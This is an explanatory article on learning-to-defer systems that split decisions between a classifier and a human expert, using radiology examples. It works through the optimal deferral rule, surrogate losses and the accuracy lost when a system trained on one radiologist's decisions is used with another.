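# Learning to defer to unseen human experts: why systems trained on one expert fail with another

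## What does a learning-to-defer system learn, and from whom?

Learning to defer (L2D) is a machine learning technique for dividing decisions between a model and a human expert. For each case, the system either predicts by itself or hands the case to the expert, who then decides alone. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a radiology department, where a technician takes the image and the system then either makes the diagnosis or sends the image to the on-call radiologist.

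A hospital could instead show the model's prediction to the radiologist as a second opinion, but this can work badly. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays. Seeing an AI's predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. Given those errors, the best arrangement sent most patients either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

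An L2D system has two parts. The classifier predicts the label, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. The rejector decides whether the case goes to the classifier or to the expert. Developers train both on triples (x, y, m), where x is the case (here the image), y is its true label and m is a human expert's decision on it. A recorded decision on a case with a known label is a demonstration, and the person who made it is a training expert.

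Even when radiologists supply both y and m, the two are distinct. In the chest X-ray example in *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023), the true label y could be the consensus of three or more radiologists, while m is the reading of a single radiologist who took no part in the consensus. Such data are expensive because every training case needs both y and m.

### The best rule for handing over a case

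The aim is to make the system as a whole wrong as seldom as possible. Write h(x) for the classifier's prediction, and let r(x) be 0 when the rejector keeps the case for the classifier and 1 when it defers. The loss is then

L(h, r) = E { (1 − r(x)) · I(h(x) ≠ y) + r(x) · I(m ≠ y) }

where E is the average over cases, and I(…) equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. For any one case only one of the two terms counts, so L is the share of all cases that the system gets wrong. System accuracy is 1 − L. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out this loss, and Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, still start from it.

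The best rule follows from looking at one case at a time. Suppose the classifier answers case x. If it predicts label k, it is right with probability P(k|x), the probability of that label given the image. It does best by predicting the most probable label, and its chance of being right is then the largest of the label probabilities. Call this the classifier correctness, c(x). Suppose instead that the expert answers. The chance of a right answer is now the expert correctness, q(x). The two chances of error are 1 − c(x) and 1 − q(x), and the loss is lowest if the smaller one always applies:

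defer when q(x) ≥ c(x).

If the probability of pneumonia given an image is 80%, then c(x) = 0.8. The case should go to a radiologist who is right on such images 90% of the time, but not to one who is right 70% of the time. Their accuracy on other images doesn't affect this decision.

An expert can beat the best possible classifier only by using information that is not in the image. If the expert has only the image, their answer is linked to the true label only through it. Their chance of being right is then a weighted average of the label probabilities, which can't exceed the largest of them, and the best classifier already achieves that. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), who proposed learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly*, assumed that the human has such extra information. In radiology, it is in the patient's record. Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists the clinical history (the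 treating doctor's reasons for the scan, vital signs and laboratory results) for some of the readings in their experiment, and this improved their diagnoses. Privacy law and logistics make this material hard to obtain for training an AI.

Real classifiers also fall short of the best possible one, so an expert can improve on the model's predictions even without seeing more than the model does. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) compared individual radiologists, who had only the image, with eight leading algorithms from a public X-ray competition. The radiologists did not consistently beat the algorithms on average, but they beat all eight on a large subset of the cases.

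### From rejection to deferral

The idea that a classifier might decline to answer, or "reject" an input, is much older than L2D and gives the rejector its name. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied how machines reading printed characters, some damaged by bad printing or noise in the device, could achieve the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. The VisionBib bibliography, in *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues*, lists the paper as the first to introduce rejection into classification.

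In a later form of Chow's rule, the penalty is 1 for an error and a fixed, smaller amount for each rejection. If the rejection penalty is 0.2, as in an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the classifier answers only when its best label has a probability above 0.8. This threshold does not depend on who receives the rejected cases. In terms of q(x), this is the best deferral rule for a hypothetical expert who has an 80% chance of being right on each case.

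Madras and colleagues proved that rejection learning and learning to defer have the same objective if the expert's loss is the same on every case. A real expert's loss varies from case to case. The paper's example is a melanoma detector that does badly on non-pigmented melanomas. A rejection rule would pass these cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should keep them despite its uncertainty.

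Madras and colleagues tested the idea with simulated decision-makers. In one test, on the records of criminal defendants, the simulated expert had information that the model lacked, but they randomly flipped 30% of its answers on defendants below the mean age, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The L2D systems deferred more on older defendants, where the expert was still reliable, and the best of them beat both the expert and a classifier working alone.

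### A loss that training can minimise

The best rule depends on q(x) and c(x), which are unknown. Each training triple records only one outcome, such as whether a particular radiologist was right about a particular image. Gradient descent can't directly minimize the number of errors that the classifier and rejector make on these triples. It trains a neural network through small changes to its parameters, each in the direction that lowers the loss. An error count gives no such direction, because most small changes leave every decision the same, and the count changes abruptly when a decision flips.

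Other search methods also run into trouble. Mozannar and colleagues studied about the simplest version of the problem, with two labels, a linear classifier, a linear rejector, and a guarantee that some classifier-rejector pair makes no errors. Without deferral, linear programming solves the corresponding problem efficiently. With deferral, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a pair that beats the 50% error rate of coin-flipping by any fixed margin, however small. Their proof assumes that the complexity classes NP and RP are not equal, as most computer scientists believe. Their own exact method works only on problems of moderate size.

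Learning-to-defer systems are usually trained with a surrogate loss, a smooth objective that stands in for the error count. The surrogate should be consistent, which *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) defines as meaning that as the surrogate approaches its lowest possible value, so does the loss of the resulting decisions. The approach of Madras and colleagues lacked this property, but Mozannar and Sontag found a loss that has it for any number of labels.

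Their device is to treat deferral as one more label. With K possible diagnoses, the network has K + 1 outputs: a score g_k(x) for each diagnosis and a score g_defer(x) for handing over. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k(x) = exp(g_k(x)) / (sum of the exponentials of all K + 1 scores)

and likewise for p_defer(x). The loss on one training triple is

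− log p_y(x) − I(m = y) · log p_defer(x).

The first term is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. It is large when the output for the true label, p_y(x), is small, so training raises that output. The second term raises the defer output in the same way, but only on triples where the expert was right. Where the expert was wrong, the second term is zero, and raising p_y(x) tends to lower the defer output because all the outputs must add up to 1. Where the expert was right, training pushes both outputs up, but their sum cannot exceed 1. The trained system defers if the defer output is at least as high as the highest output for any diagnosis. Otherwise, it chooses the diagnosis with the highest output.

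To see where training leads, imagine a great many triples with the same x. In a share P(k|x) of them the true label is k, and in a share q(x) the expert was right. The average loss is

− P(1|x) · log p_1(x) − … − P(K|x) · log p_K(x) − q(x) · log p_defer(x).

Each logarithm has a weight. The label probabilities add up to 1, so the weights together add up to 1 + q(x). At the minimum, the outputs must be in proportion to their weights: if one output had more weight for its size than another, shifting a little of the total towards it would lower the sum. (Mozannar and Sontag reach the same point by setting the derivatives to zero.) The outputs add up to 1, so each is its weight divided by 1 + q(x):

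p_k(x) = P(k|x) / (1 + q(x))

p_defer(x) = q(x) / (1 + q(x)).

All the outputs have the same denominator, so the defer output is at least as large as the largest diagnosis output exactly when q(x) ≥ c(x). The best rule is to defer in exactly those cases.

For the image with an 80% probability of pneumonia and the radiologist who is right 90% of the time, the outputs are 0.42 for pneumonia, 0.11 for no pneumonia and 0.47 for deferral, so the system defers. If the system had been trained on the decisions of the radiologist who is right 70% of the time, the outputs would be 0.47, 0.12 and 0.41, and it would classify the image itself.

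This guarantee assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. Mozannar and colleagues built a simple synthetic problem that a linear classifier and rejector could together solve perfectly, but training with any of the surrogates available at the time failed to produce a good pair.

The outputs can also be poor probability estimates. At the minimum of the training loss, q(x), the chance that the expert is right, equals p_defer(x) / (1 − p_defer(x)), so the defer output should never exceed one half. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, give the example of an expert who is always right and a classifier that can't distinguish between two labels for an image. The ideal outputs are 1/4 for each label and 1/2 for deferring. But a softmax output can take any value between 0 and 1, and a defer output above one half makes the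 estimate of q(x) greater than 1. This happened for 39.4% of test images when they trained a system with a simulated expert on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their remedy makes each output a separate yes-or-no estimate, so the defer output estimates q(x) directly.

*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) traced the fault to the symmetry of the loss and repaired it while keeping the softmax. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) estimates the label probabilities and each expert's correctness separately. The original loss is still in use, and *DeferredSeg* (2026), a paper on medical image segmentation, describes the softmax form as commonly used. The choice among these losses matters little for the question of who the expert is, because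 they all use the same information about the expert, which is whether each recorded decision was right.

### Where the expert enters

In the softmax loss, the factor I(m = y) records whether the expert was right. Mozannar and Sontag had expert decisions for only a small part of their images, so they trained a separate model to predict whether the expert errs and used its predictions for the rest. They did not need to know which wrong label the expert would have chosen. The resulting system was 96.29% accurate, against 95.09% for a rival method that trains the classifier without regard to the expert, models the expert separately and compares the two confidences. The expert in that test was a composite of crowdworkers, whose label for each image was drawn at random from those that fifty people had given. This composite annotator was 91.0% accurate on cats and 97.8% on horses.

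The rejector learns where the expert decisions in its training data tended to be right. This can be valuable even when the expert is poor overall. In another CIFAR-10 test, the simulated expert was perfect on five of the ten classes and guessed at random on the rest, so it was right about 55% of the time. A classifier alone scored 90.47%, while the classifier and expert together reached 93.4% because the system deferred mostly where the expert was strong. A version of Madras and colleagues' approach almost never deferred in this test and scored 90.40%.

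Mozannar and Sontag also ran a test on CheXpert, a collection of over 224,000 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. They trained the system to detect five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. The experts were again synthetic. One was always right if the image showed support devices and right 70% of the time if it did not. They reasoned that a patient with such devices may have a medical history that the expert knows about. Because a radiologist's time is limited, they measured performance at every level of coverage, the share of cases that the classifier keeps.

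They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 when a system ranks every patient with the finding above every patient without it. At its best coverage, the L2D system beat the same rival method by 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the finding. For an enlarged heart, the lead was 0.042 with this uneven expert but only 0.005 with an expert who was right 70% of the time on every image, so most of the advantage on that finding came from fitting one expert's pattern of strengths.

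Mozannar and Sontag point out that their test favors the classifier in one respect. They treat what expert radiologists see in the X-ray alone as the ground truth, so a good enough classifier with enough data would never need an expert. They therefore repeated the test with the left part of each image hidden from the model. Performance dropped, but the gap between the methods remained.

The training expert can also affect the classifier. Mozannar and Sontag allow a weight on the first term of the loss for cases that the expert got right. A weight below 1 makes training focus less on those cases and more on the ones the expert got wrong. In a synthetic test with linear models, which could not fit all the data at once, a weight of 0 raised system accuracy by an average of 6.39 percentage points over the rival method. However, Verma and Nalisnick note that the loss is consistent only when the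 weight is 1. A classifier trained with a lower weight may be weak on the cases the training expert handled well, which is reasonable as long as the system still defers to that expert.

The training triples don't identify the expert, and the rejector is a function of x alone, so its decision to hand over an image stays the same when another radiologist takes over the shift. Suppose the system learned from a radiologist who is right 90% of the time, and so defers on an image that the model would get right 80% of the time. It will also send that image to a colleague who is right only 70% of the time. That colleague is an unseen expert, someone who is available when the system is used but whose demonstrations were not in the training data.

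Madras and colleagues suggested that developers could collect decisions from many people, and that common trends in human decision-making might let a model work with people whose decisions were not in its training data. Mozannar and Sontag's team expected a new human expert to need "minimal onboarding" so that the algorithm could adjust to that person's strengths and weaknesses, according to Miliard's news report on their system, *New AI diagnostic tool knows when to defer to a human*. The team had not yet tested the system with human experts. In March 2024, Tailor and colleagues wrote that all existing L2D systems assumed that the expert available in use had also provided the training data. Their method dropped that assumption, and several later ones relax it too.

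## Why does the system fail when a different expert takes the case?

A rejector trained on expert A's decisions learns to compare q_A(x), A's chance of being right on case x, with c(x), the classifier's chance of being right. When radiologist B is on duty instead, the best rule compares c(x) with q_B(x), B's chance of being right, but the rejector still uses q_A(x).

Tailor and colleagues describe three ways this could happen in a radiology department: "a radiologist from a neighboring hospital is filling in", someone new has joined the staff, or a radiologist who supplied training data now suffers from "some form of mental decline". The stand-in and the new hire are unseen experts. The radiologist in decline is known, but the old demonstrations no longer match their decisions, so the rejector goes wrong in the same way. In March 2024, Tailor and colleagues wrote that a hospital using existing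 systems would need an entirely new system whenever one doctor took over from another, though developers might reuse earlier models or data. Since then, *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025), *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Montreuil, Dang and colleagues, 2026) have also proposed systems for unseen experts or for a changing pool of them.

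Tailor and colleagues support their claim that all existing systems assumed a match by citing *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* by Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022). That paper critiques L2D, using fraud detection in online shopping as its example. Its objections imply the assumption, though it doesn't state it explicitly. L2D needs a recorded human decision for every training case and, if several people share the work, one from each of them. It also can't represent people whose behavior changes as they learn or revise their beliefs.

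Mozannar and Sontag's team said a new expert would need "minimal onboarding", according to their university's 2020 announcement, MIT News' *An automated health care system that understands when to step in*, which does not quantify "minimal". In the one test where Mozannar and Sontag had to model an expert from a limited set of decisions, they used 5,000 labeled images, which is a lot to ask of a radiologist who is covering for a week.

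### What a mismatch costs

Suppose that training has gone perfectly, so the classifier is the best possible one and the rejector follows A's best rule exactly. B is now on duty. Under B's own best rule, the chance of a right decision on case x would be the larger of q_B(x) and c(x). A's rule does just as well whenever it makes the same choice. It can make the wrong choice in two ways:

- **Over-deferral:** q_A(x) ≥ c(x) > q_B(x). A's rule hands over a case that the classifier should keep, and the chance of a right decision is q_B(x) instead of c(x).
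- **Under-deferral:** q_B(x) > c(x) > q_A(x). A's rule keeps a case that should go to B, and the chance is c(x) instead of q_B(x).

Either way, the loss on that case is the gap between q_B(x) and c(x). Averaged over all cases, the cost of using A's rule with B is

cost = E { |q_B(x) − c(x)| · I(the two experts' best rules disagree on x) }.

The rules disagree only when c(x) lies between q_A(x) and q_B(x). The distance from q_B(x) to c(x) is then no greater than the distance from q_B(x) to q_A(x), which gives a simple upper limit:

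cost ≤ E |q_A(x) − q_B(x)|.

If two radiologists' chances of being right on a given case differ by 5 percentage points on average, replacing one with the other makes the system at most 5 points less accurate than a system fitted to the new radiologist. This holds for any classifier. But the limit depends on the differences on individual cases, which can be large even when the two radiologists have the same overall accuracy.

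A mismatch between experts does no harm to the deferral rule where both experts' accuracies are on the same side of c(x). Suppose the classifier would get an image right 80% of the time. If A is right on such images 95% of the time and B 82%, the best rule for either expert is to defer. Accuracy drops by 13 points when B takes over, but no other rule would do better. If A is right 75% of the time and B only 30%, both rules leave the image to the classifier, so B's lower accuracy has no effect. If A is right 81% of the time and B 79%, the rules disagree, but deferring to B instead of using the classifier lowers accuracy by only one point.

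Large losses therefore occur only when the experts differ a lot in accuracy and the classifier's accuracy falls between theirs, well away from B's. If an AI were better than every radiologist on every image, or worse than all of them, it would make no difference whose decisions had trained the rejector, and there would be little reason to use L2D. Deferral is useful when people and the model are good at different things, which is also when a mismatch can do damage. Tailor and colleagues' statement that "the system will break" if the expert's behavior changes is true of some pairs of experts, but others could replace each other without any loss from the deferral rule.

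More training data from A does not solve this problem. A real rejector has only an estimate of q_A(x), so by the same argument as before, the performance lost with B is at most the average distance between that estimate and q_B(x). This distance is at most the estimate's error about A plus the difference between A and B. More data from A can shrink the error but not the difference. The guarantees proved for L2D losses do not cover that difference either. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, for example, proves a limit on how far a system falls short of the best rule when training does not fully minimize the loss, but that rule is the best one for the experts who supplied the decisions.

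### Two radiologists and one AI

In an invented example, a hospital's X-rays fall into three groups: routine cases, fractures, and interstitial disease (conditions that inflame or scar the tissue around the lungs' air sacs). All images within a group are equally hard.

| Cases | Share of all cases | AI right | A right | B right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60% | 95% | 92% | 92% |
| Fractures | 25% | 80% | 95% | 70% |
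| Interstitial disease | 15% | 77% | 60% | 90% |

Expert A beats the AI only on fractures, so a system trained on A's decisions defers fractures and handles everything else itself. With A on duty, its accuracy is 0.60 × 95 + 0.25 × 95 + 0.15 × 77 = 92.3%. With B on duty, who gets 70% of fractures right, accuracy falls to 0.60 × 95 + 0.25 × 70 + 0.15 × 77 = 86.05%. A system trained on B's decisions would defer only interstitial disease.

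| Arrangement | Cases decided correctly |
|---|---|
| A's rule, A on duty | 92.3% |
| B's rule, B on duty | 90.5% |
| AI alone | 88.55% |
| A alone | 87.95% |
| B alone | 86.2% |
| A's rule, B on duty | 86.05% |

When B is on duty, the hospital would do better if B read every case without the AI, and better still if the AI read every case without B.

The change of shift lowers accuracy by 6.25 points. Of these, 1.8 would be lost even with the right rule, because B and the AI together would reach only 90.5%. The other 4.45 points are lost because the rule is wrong: 25% × 10 = 2.5 points for fractures that the AI should have kept, and 15% × 13 = 1.95 points for interstitial disease that B should have seen. The formula gives an upper limit of 25% × 25 + 15% × 30 = 10.75 points, so the limit holds by a wide margin.

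Comparing the radiologists' overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. A and B are less than two points apart, so a manager could reasonably think them interchangeable.

Over-deferral can also make the system worse than the AI alone. Under-deferral only misses a possible improvement, because a case that the system wrongly keeps still gets the AI's answer. The system differs from the AI alone only on the cases it defers, which here are all fractures, and B is 10 points worse than the AI on those. Patients with fractures bear this whole loss, and their rate of wrong readings rises from 5% under A to 30% under B.

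The system looks the same as before because it still defers 25% of cases and gives each image the same scores. Someone who checked the deferred cases against later diagnoses would eventually notice that B reads fractures badly, but they wouldn't discover that B is good at reading interstitial disease, because the system never sends B those cases.

Leitão and colleagues point out that in normal operation, people decide only the cases they receive, which are not a random sample. Fraud analysts, for instance, might see only the hardest 5% of purchases. Cases that the system keeps have no human decision attached, so developers can't simply retrain an L2D system on records from its own use. A hospital that wanted to fit the system to B would have to ask B to read cases outside the normal workflow.

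### What simulations show

Tailor and colleagues demonstrated both kinds of error in a small simulation with two labels. Each case was a point in a plane, and the points formed three clusters. Two clusters each contained only one label, so a classifier could learn them easily. The third was split evenly between the two labels, and a classifier could do no better than chance. The three simulated experts were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, regardless of where the point lay.

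An ordinary L2D system, trained on 6,000 examples, deferred in the same region whichever expert was available. It therefore deferred too much to the 1% expert and too little to the 95% expert. In the mixed cluster, where the system's own guesses are right 50% of the time, each point wrongly deferred to the 1% expert lowers the chance of a correct answer by 50 − 1 = 49 percentage points, and each point wrongly kept from the 95% expert lowers it by 95 − 50 = 45. A version of the system that received information about the current expert never deferred to the worst expert and deferred the whole mixed cluster to the best.

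The ordinary system learned from all three experts together, so this is not quite a test of a system trained on one person and used with another. It was fitted to their average, an expert who would be right about 59% of the time. That is better than a coin toss, and the best rule for such an expert is to defer the whole mixed cluster, which would also have been right for the 95% expert. The averaging therefore explains the over-deferral, but the under-deferral seems to come from imperfect training. The experts are also extreme. In a task with two labels, someone who is right 1% of the time would be an excellent guide if the system reversed every answer.

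Mozannar and Sontag did not test a straight swap either, but their CIFAR-10 figures allow a rough estimate of its effect. Their simulated expert was perfect on five of the ten classes and guessed on the rest. The trained system classified 71.35% of the test images itself, with 95.42% accuracy. It deferred the other 28.65% to the expert, which was right on 88.81% of them. Since the expert's guesses were right one time in ten, about 88% of the deferred images must have come from the five classes it knew.

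An expert who is perfect on the other five classes and guesses on these would get only about 21% of the deferred images right. Replacing the first expert with this one would lower the system's accuracy from about 93% to about 74%, far below that of the classifier alone, even though the two experts are equally accurate overall.

Training the system to fit the original expert more closely would make it less accurate after the swap. The best rule for that expert defers every image from the five strong classes, because the expert is never wrong on them. These classes make up half of all images, and the new expert would get nine in ten of them wrong. Even with a flawless classifier for the other half, the system could not exceed 55% accuracy. The trained system is more accurate than this rule after the swap only because it had not fitted the original expert completely.

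Few real colleagues are such perfect opposites, but milder differences are easier to imagine, and they can depend on traits that matter for fairness, such as dialect. Mozannar and Sontag also tested their system on sorting tweets into hate speech, offensive language or neither. One simulated expert gave the right label with probability 0.75 for tweets in African-American English and 0.9 for other tweets, and otherwise guessed. A second expert had these probabilities reversed. The classifier alone was 88.26% accurate, which is between each expert's accuracy on the two groups of tweets. They trained a separate system for each expert, reaching 92.91% accuracy with the first and 90.42% with the second. If the experts were swapped, each system would tend to send its new expert the group of tweets which that expert labels less accurately.

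### Does the classifier fit the training expert too?

The classifier considered so far is the best possible one, which is the same for every expert. At the minimum of the softmax loss, a more accurate expert lowers all the diagnosis outputs by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. If training does fit the classifier to expert A, the cause must be limited data, a model too simple to fit everything, or a loss designed to favor some cases.

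In the two-radiologist example, suppose training alongside A had left the classifier at 70% on fractures instead of 80%. This would not show while A is on duty, because A reads all the fractures and the total would still be 92.3%. If B then took over and the hospital installed a rejector that is ideal for B, the system would reach only 88.0% instead of 90.5%. The new rejector would not improve the classifier, and neither the classifier nor B is good at fractures.

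Mozannar and Sontag give a reason to fit a classifier to only some of the cases. In their constructed example, the data contain two groups of cases, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. The classifier can only draw a straight boundary, so if it trains on all the data, it will probably fit neither group. It is better to fit the classifier to the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. But if the expert were replaced by someone who was weak on the larger group, the classifier would be no help with those cases.

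It is less clear how often this happens in real training. The gradients in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* show that training with the softmax loss raises the true label's score until its output reaches 1 if the expert was wrong, but only until it reaches one half if the expert was right. The classifier therefore gets a weaker training signal on the cases that A handles well, though this need not change which label it ranks highest.

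The clearest evidence that the classifier is fitted to the expert comes from Mozannar and Sontag's synthetic test with linear models. The system beat a rival method that trains its classifier without regard to the expert, but only when the cases that the expert got right had a weight of 0, which made the classifier ignore them in training. With a weight of one half, or with the ordinary loss, the system did no better than the rival, so in that test the classifier adapted to the expert only at a weight of 0.

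Lowering the weight helped less with a large network and plenty of data. On CIFAR-10, Mozannar and Sontag tried ten simulated experts, who were perfect on one to ten classes. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 improved system accuracy by 0 to 1.3 points. Part of that gain probably came from the rejector, because the lower weight also makes the system defer more often when the expert is likely to be right. For their chest X-ray test, they trained the network for three passes through the data with an ordinary classification loss and only one with the L2D loss, so the expert had little time to influence what the network learned.

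Leitão and colleagues go further, arguing that joint training makes the classifier useless on the cases it is likely to defer. This makes the system brittle, they say, because if the fraud analysts are suddenly unavailable, the system has no competent way to decide those cases. They reason from how the training works and report no experiment. They also say that the classifier in the original system of Madras and colleagues specializes in this way, but Mozannar and Sontag report that the system trains its classifier independently of the rejector. Both accounts support Leitão and colleagues' recommendation to train the classifier first, on its own, and then the rejector, so that a change of expert affects only the rejector.

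The experiments don't show how much a fitted classifier adds to the harm from a mismatch. Mozannar and Sontag tested each system with the simulated expert it was trained on, and the added harm would appear only with a different expert.

### Why training on several experts does not solve it

In 2020, Sontag imagined a system that would work with several radiologists, each more experienced with different patients, according to MIT News. Researchers have since built many such systems. In multi-expert L2D, the rejector decides both whether to defer and to whom. The best rule is to find the expert most likely to be right on the case and defer to that person if the probability that they are right is at least c(x).

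The usual design extends the softmax loss. With K diagnoses and J experts, the network has K + J outputs, one for each diagnosis and one for each expert. The loss for a training case is

− log p_y(x) − I(m_1 = y) · log p_defer,1(x) − … − I(m_J = y) · log p_defer,J(x),

where m_j is the decision of expert j. Each expert who was right has their own output raised. At the minimum, the output for expert j is q_j(x) / (1 + S(x)), where S(x) is the sum of all the experts' chances of being right, and the output for diagnosis k is P(k|x) / (1 + S(x)).

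This works for an ordinary staff rota. All the outputs share a denominator, so when some experts are off duty, the system can ignore their outputs and compare the rest. If A and B had both supplied demonstrations, the hospital in the example could use A's output on A's shifts and B's on B's without losing anything.

A system trained to choose among several experts has no output for a newcomer. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) adds one extra label for each of a set of "pre-defined experts". *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (2021) lets the system consult a committee, but also chooses its members from a fixed list. The stand-in from the neighboring hospital is not on either list. The system could treat the stand-in as one of the regular staff and use that person's output, but this recreates the original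 mismatch, and the same formula gives the loss. Picking the colleague who most resembles the stand-in could reduce the loss, but the system would need to know something about the stand-in's decisions. In June 2025, *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* still listed previously unseen experts as future work.

The loss above requires a decision from each expert on each training case, so listing every possible expert in advance would mean collecting decisions from every radiologist in the region who could cover a shift. Leitão and colleagues point out that this is wasteful for a working team, because if all n members review every deferred case, the team gets through only 1/n as many. The list also can't include anyone who hasn't been hired yet.

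A longer list of experts can also make the system less accurate. Each added expert increases the denominator 1 + S(x), which brings the outputs for the diagnoses closer together. With one radiologist who is right 90% of the time, the image with an 80% probability of pneumonia has outputs of 0.42 for pneumonia and 0.11 for no pneumonia. With eight such radiologists, the outputs are 0.10 and 0.02, and the network has more trouble learning which is larger. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect with real human annotators on two image collections. Going from two experts to eight raised the system's error from 1.32% to 3.35% on Chaoyang and from 15.17% to 16.72% on MiceBone. In theory, extra experts should never increase the error, because the system can ignore them.

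Liu and colleagues address this by rewarding only one expert on each training case, the highest-scoring of those who were right. With eight experts, this cut the errors to 2.04% and 13.35%. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* argues that this method pushes down the scores of all the other experts who were right, so the system can overlook a specialist in rare cases. The paper's own method gives each expert a separate yes-or-no output so that they no longer compete, but it still needs one output for every named expert.

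*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids training a rejector. It applies conformal prediction to an existing classifier, a statistical technique that gives each image a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. When the set leaves doubt, the system sends the image to the expert who seems most suitable. Adding an expert doesn't require retraining a network, and the method needed up to 91.3% fewer expert labels than trained L2D systems. But the system estimates suitability from a small set of cases that each expert has already assessed, and the paper leaves experts without such a record to future work.

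## How much do radiologists differ, and how often is the reader someone new?

If any two radiologists were equally likely to be right on every image, a deferral rule fitted to one would work as well for the other. Tailor and colleagues make a weaker assumption. Radiologists who might work at the same hospital "have presumably received similar training and certifications", which should produce common patterns that a system can learn from some of them and apply to the rest. The newcomer only has to come from the same population as the training experts. How much this helps depends on how much radiologists in that population differ and on whether stand-ins belong to it.

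### Differences in overall accuracy

The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is well suited to measuring differences between readers, because all the radiologists read cases from one pool of 324 patients and used the same software. The AI outperformed 78% of them, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85, where guessing would score 0.5. The radiologists' scores varied widely, even after each score was adjusted towards the group average to reduce the effect of luck. In 2022, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu had already documented large differences in skill among radiologists diagnosing pneumonia.

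Groups of radiologists differed much less from one another than individual radiologists did. Most participants worked for teleradiology companies, whose radiologists read scans remotely for hospitals, while 33 were on the staff of VinMec, a healthcare system in Vietnam. Agarwal and colleagues found that the two groups performed about equally well. They also found no discernible difference in accuracy between the participants and the Stanford radiologists who had originally reported on the same patients. A hospital that replaced one whole group with another might notice little change, but an L2D system hands each case to one person, so differences between individuals still matter.

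*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 140 of these radiologists on 15 findings. Without AI, their sensitivity (the share of true findings they detected) ranged from 20.0% to 92.7%, and their specificity (the share of absent findings they correctly ruled out) ranged from 81.5% to 99.2%. Chance must have widened these ranges, because most of the radiologists read only 30 patients' cases without AI. The range for the middle half of the group is more reliable, and it was still 15.3 percentage points wide for sensitivity and 4.0 for specificity.

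A system can learn how radiologists differ only if those differences persist from one set of cases to the next. Yu and colleagues tested this by measuring each radiologist's error on some cases without AI and then on different cases with AI. They defined error as the distance between the radiologist's stated probability of a finding and an expert panel's average, on a scale of 0 to 100. The differences persisted with AI. The group with the lowest error on the first cases had an average error of 8.0 points on the second, compared with 14.9 points for the group with the highest.

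The share of correct answers can make readers look better, and more alike, than they are. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reports that, across all 227 radiologists, readers without AI were right 90.1% of the time, averaged over the 15 findings. Agarwal and colleagues report 73.2% for decisions about treatment or follow-up on two broad findings. The first figure is probably higher partly because many of the 15 findings are rare, so a reader who answers "no" is usually right.

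In all these analyses, accuracy means agreement with five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital. Many findings have no better standard for comparison. For example, only imaging, surgery or an autopsy can establish that a heart is enlarged. Some of the measured variation may therefore reflect different conventions about what counts as a finding.

### Differences in threshold

Two equally skilled radiologists can give different answers because one needs less evidence to report a finding. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a radiologist reports disease when its odds exceed the weight they give a false alarm divided by the weight they give a miss. A radiologist who worries more about misses will therefore report more findings, including more false alarms.

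The VinMec radiologists seem to have read the images about as well as the two groups of teleradiologists but acted on weaker suspicions. They recommended treatment or follow-up in 40% of their decisions, compared with 27% and 23% for the teleradiologists. Their decisions matched the expert panel's verdict less often (68%, compared with 76% and 79%), but the probabilities they gave were almost as close to that verdict, with an average distance of 0.23, compared with 0.22 and 0.21. The comparison is imperfect because the groups did not all read images from the same patients.

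Skill and threshold affect the best deferral rule in different ways. Suppose that the probability of disease, given the image, is π. The reader's chance of being right is then

q(x) = π · sensitivity + (1 − π) · specificity,

where both rates are for images like this one. The classifier correctness, c(x), is the larger of π and 1 − π. Setting the two chances equal gives the range in which the system should defer:

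from (1 − specificity) / (1 − specificity + sensitivity)

to specificity / (specificity + 1 − sensitivity).

*Clinical application of chest CT image screening combined with nanopore targeted sequencing* (2026) reports how three radiologists did when looking for tuberculosis on chest CT scans. The last column below applies the formula to their results, assuming for simplicity that each reader's two rates are the same for every scan.

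| Reader's experience | Sensitivity | Specificity | Defer if the probability of tuberculosis is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 73% | 82% | 19% to 75% |
| 15 years | 69% | 74% | 27% to 70% |
| 22 years | 84% | 63% | 31% to 79% |

The reader with 15 years of experience did worse than the one with 8 years on both measures, so the range of cases this reader should receive shrinks at both ends. The reader with 22 years found more tuberculosis but raised more false alarms, so the whole range moves up. This reader is more useful on scans that probably show the disease and less useful on scans that probably don't.

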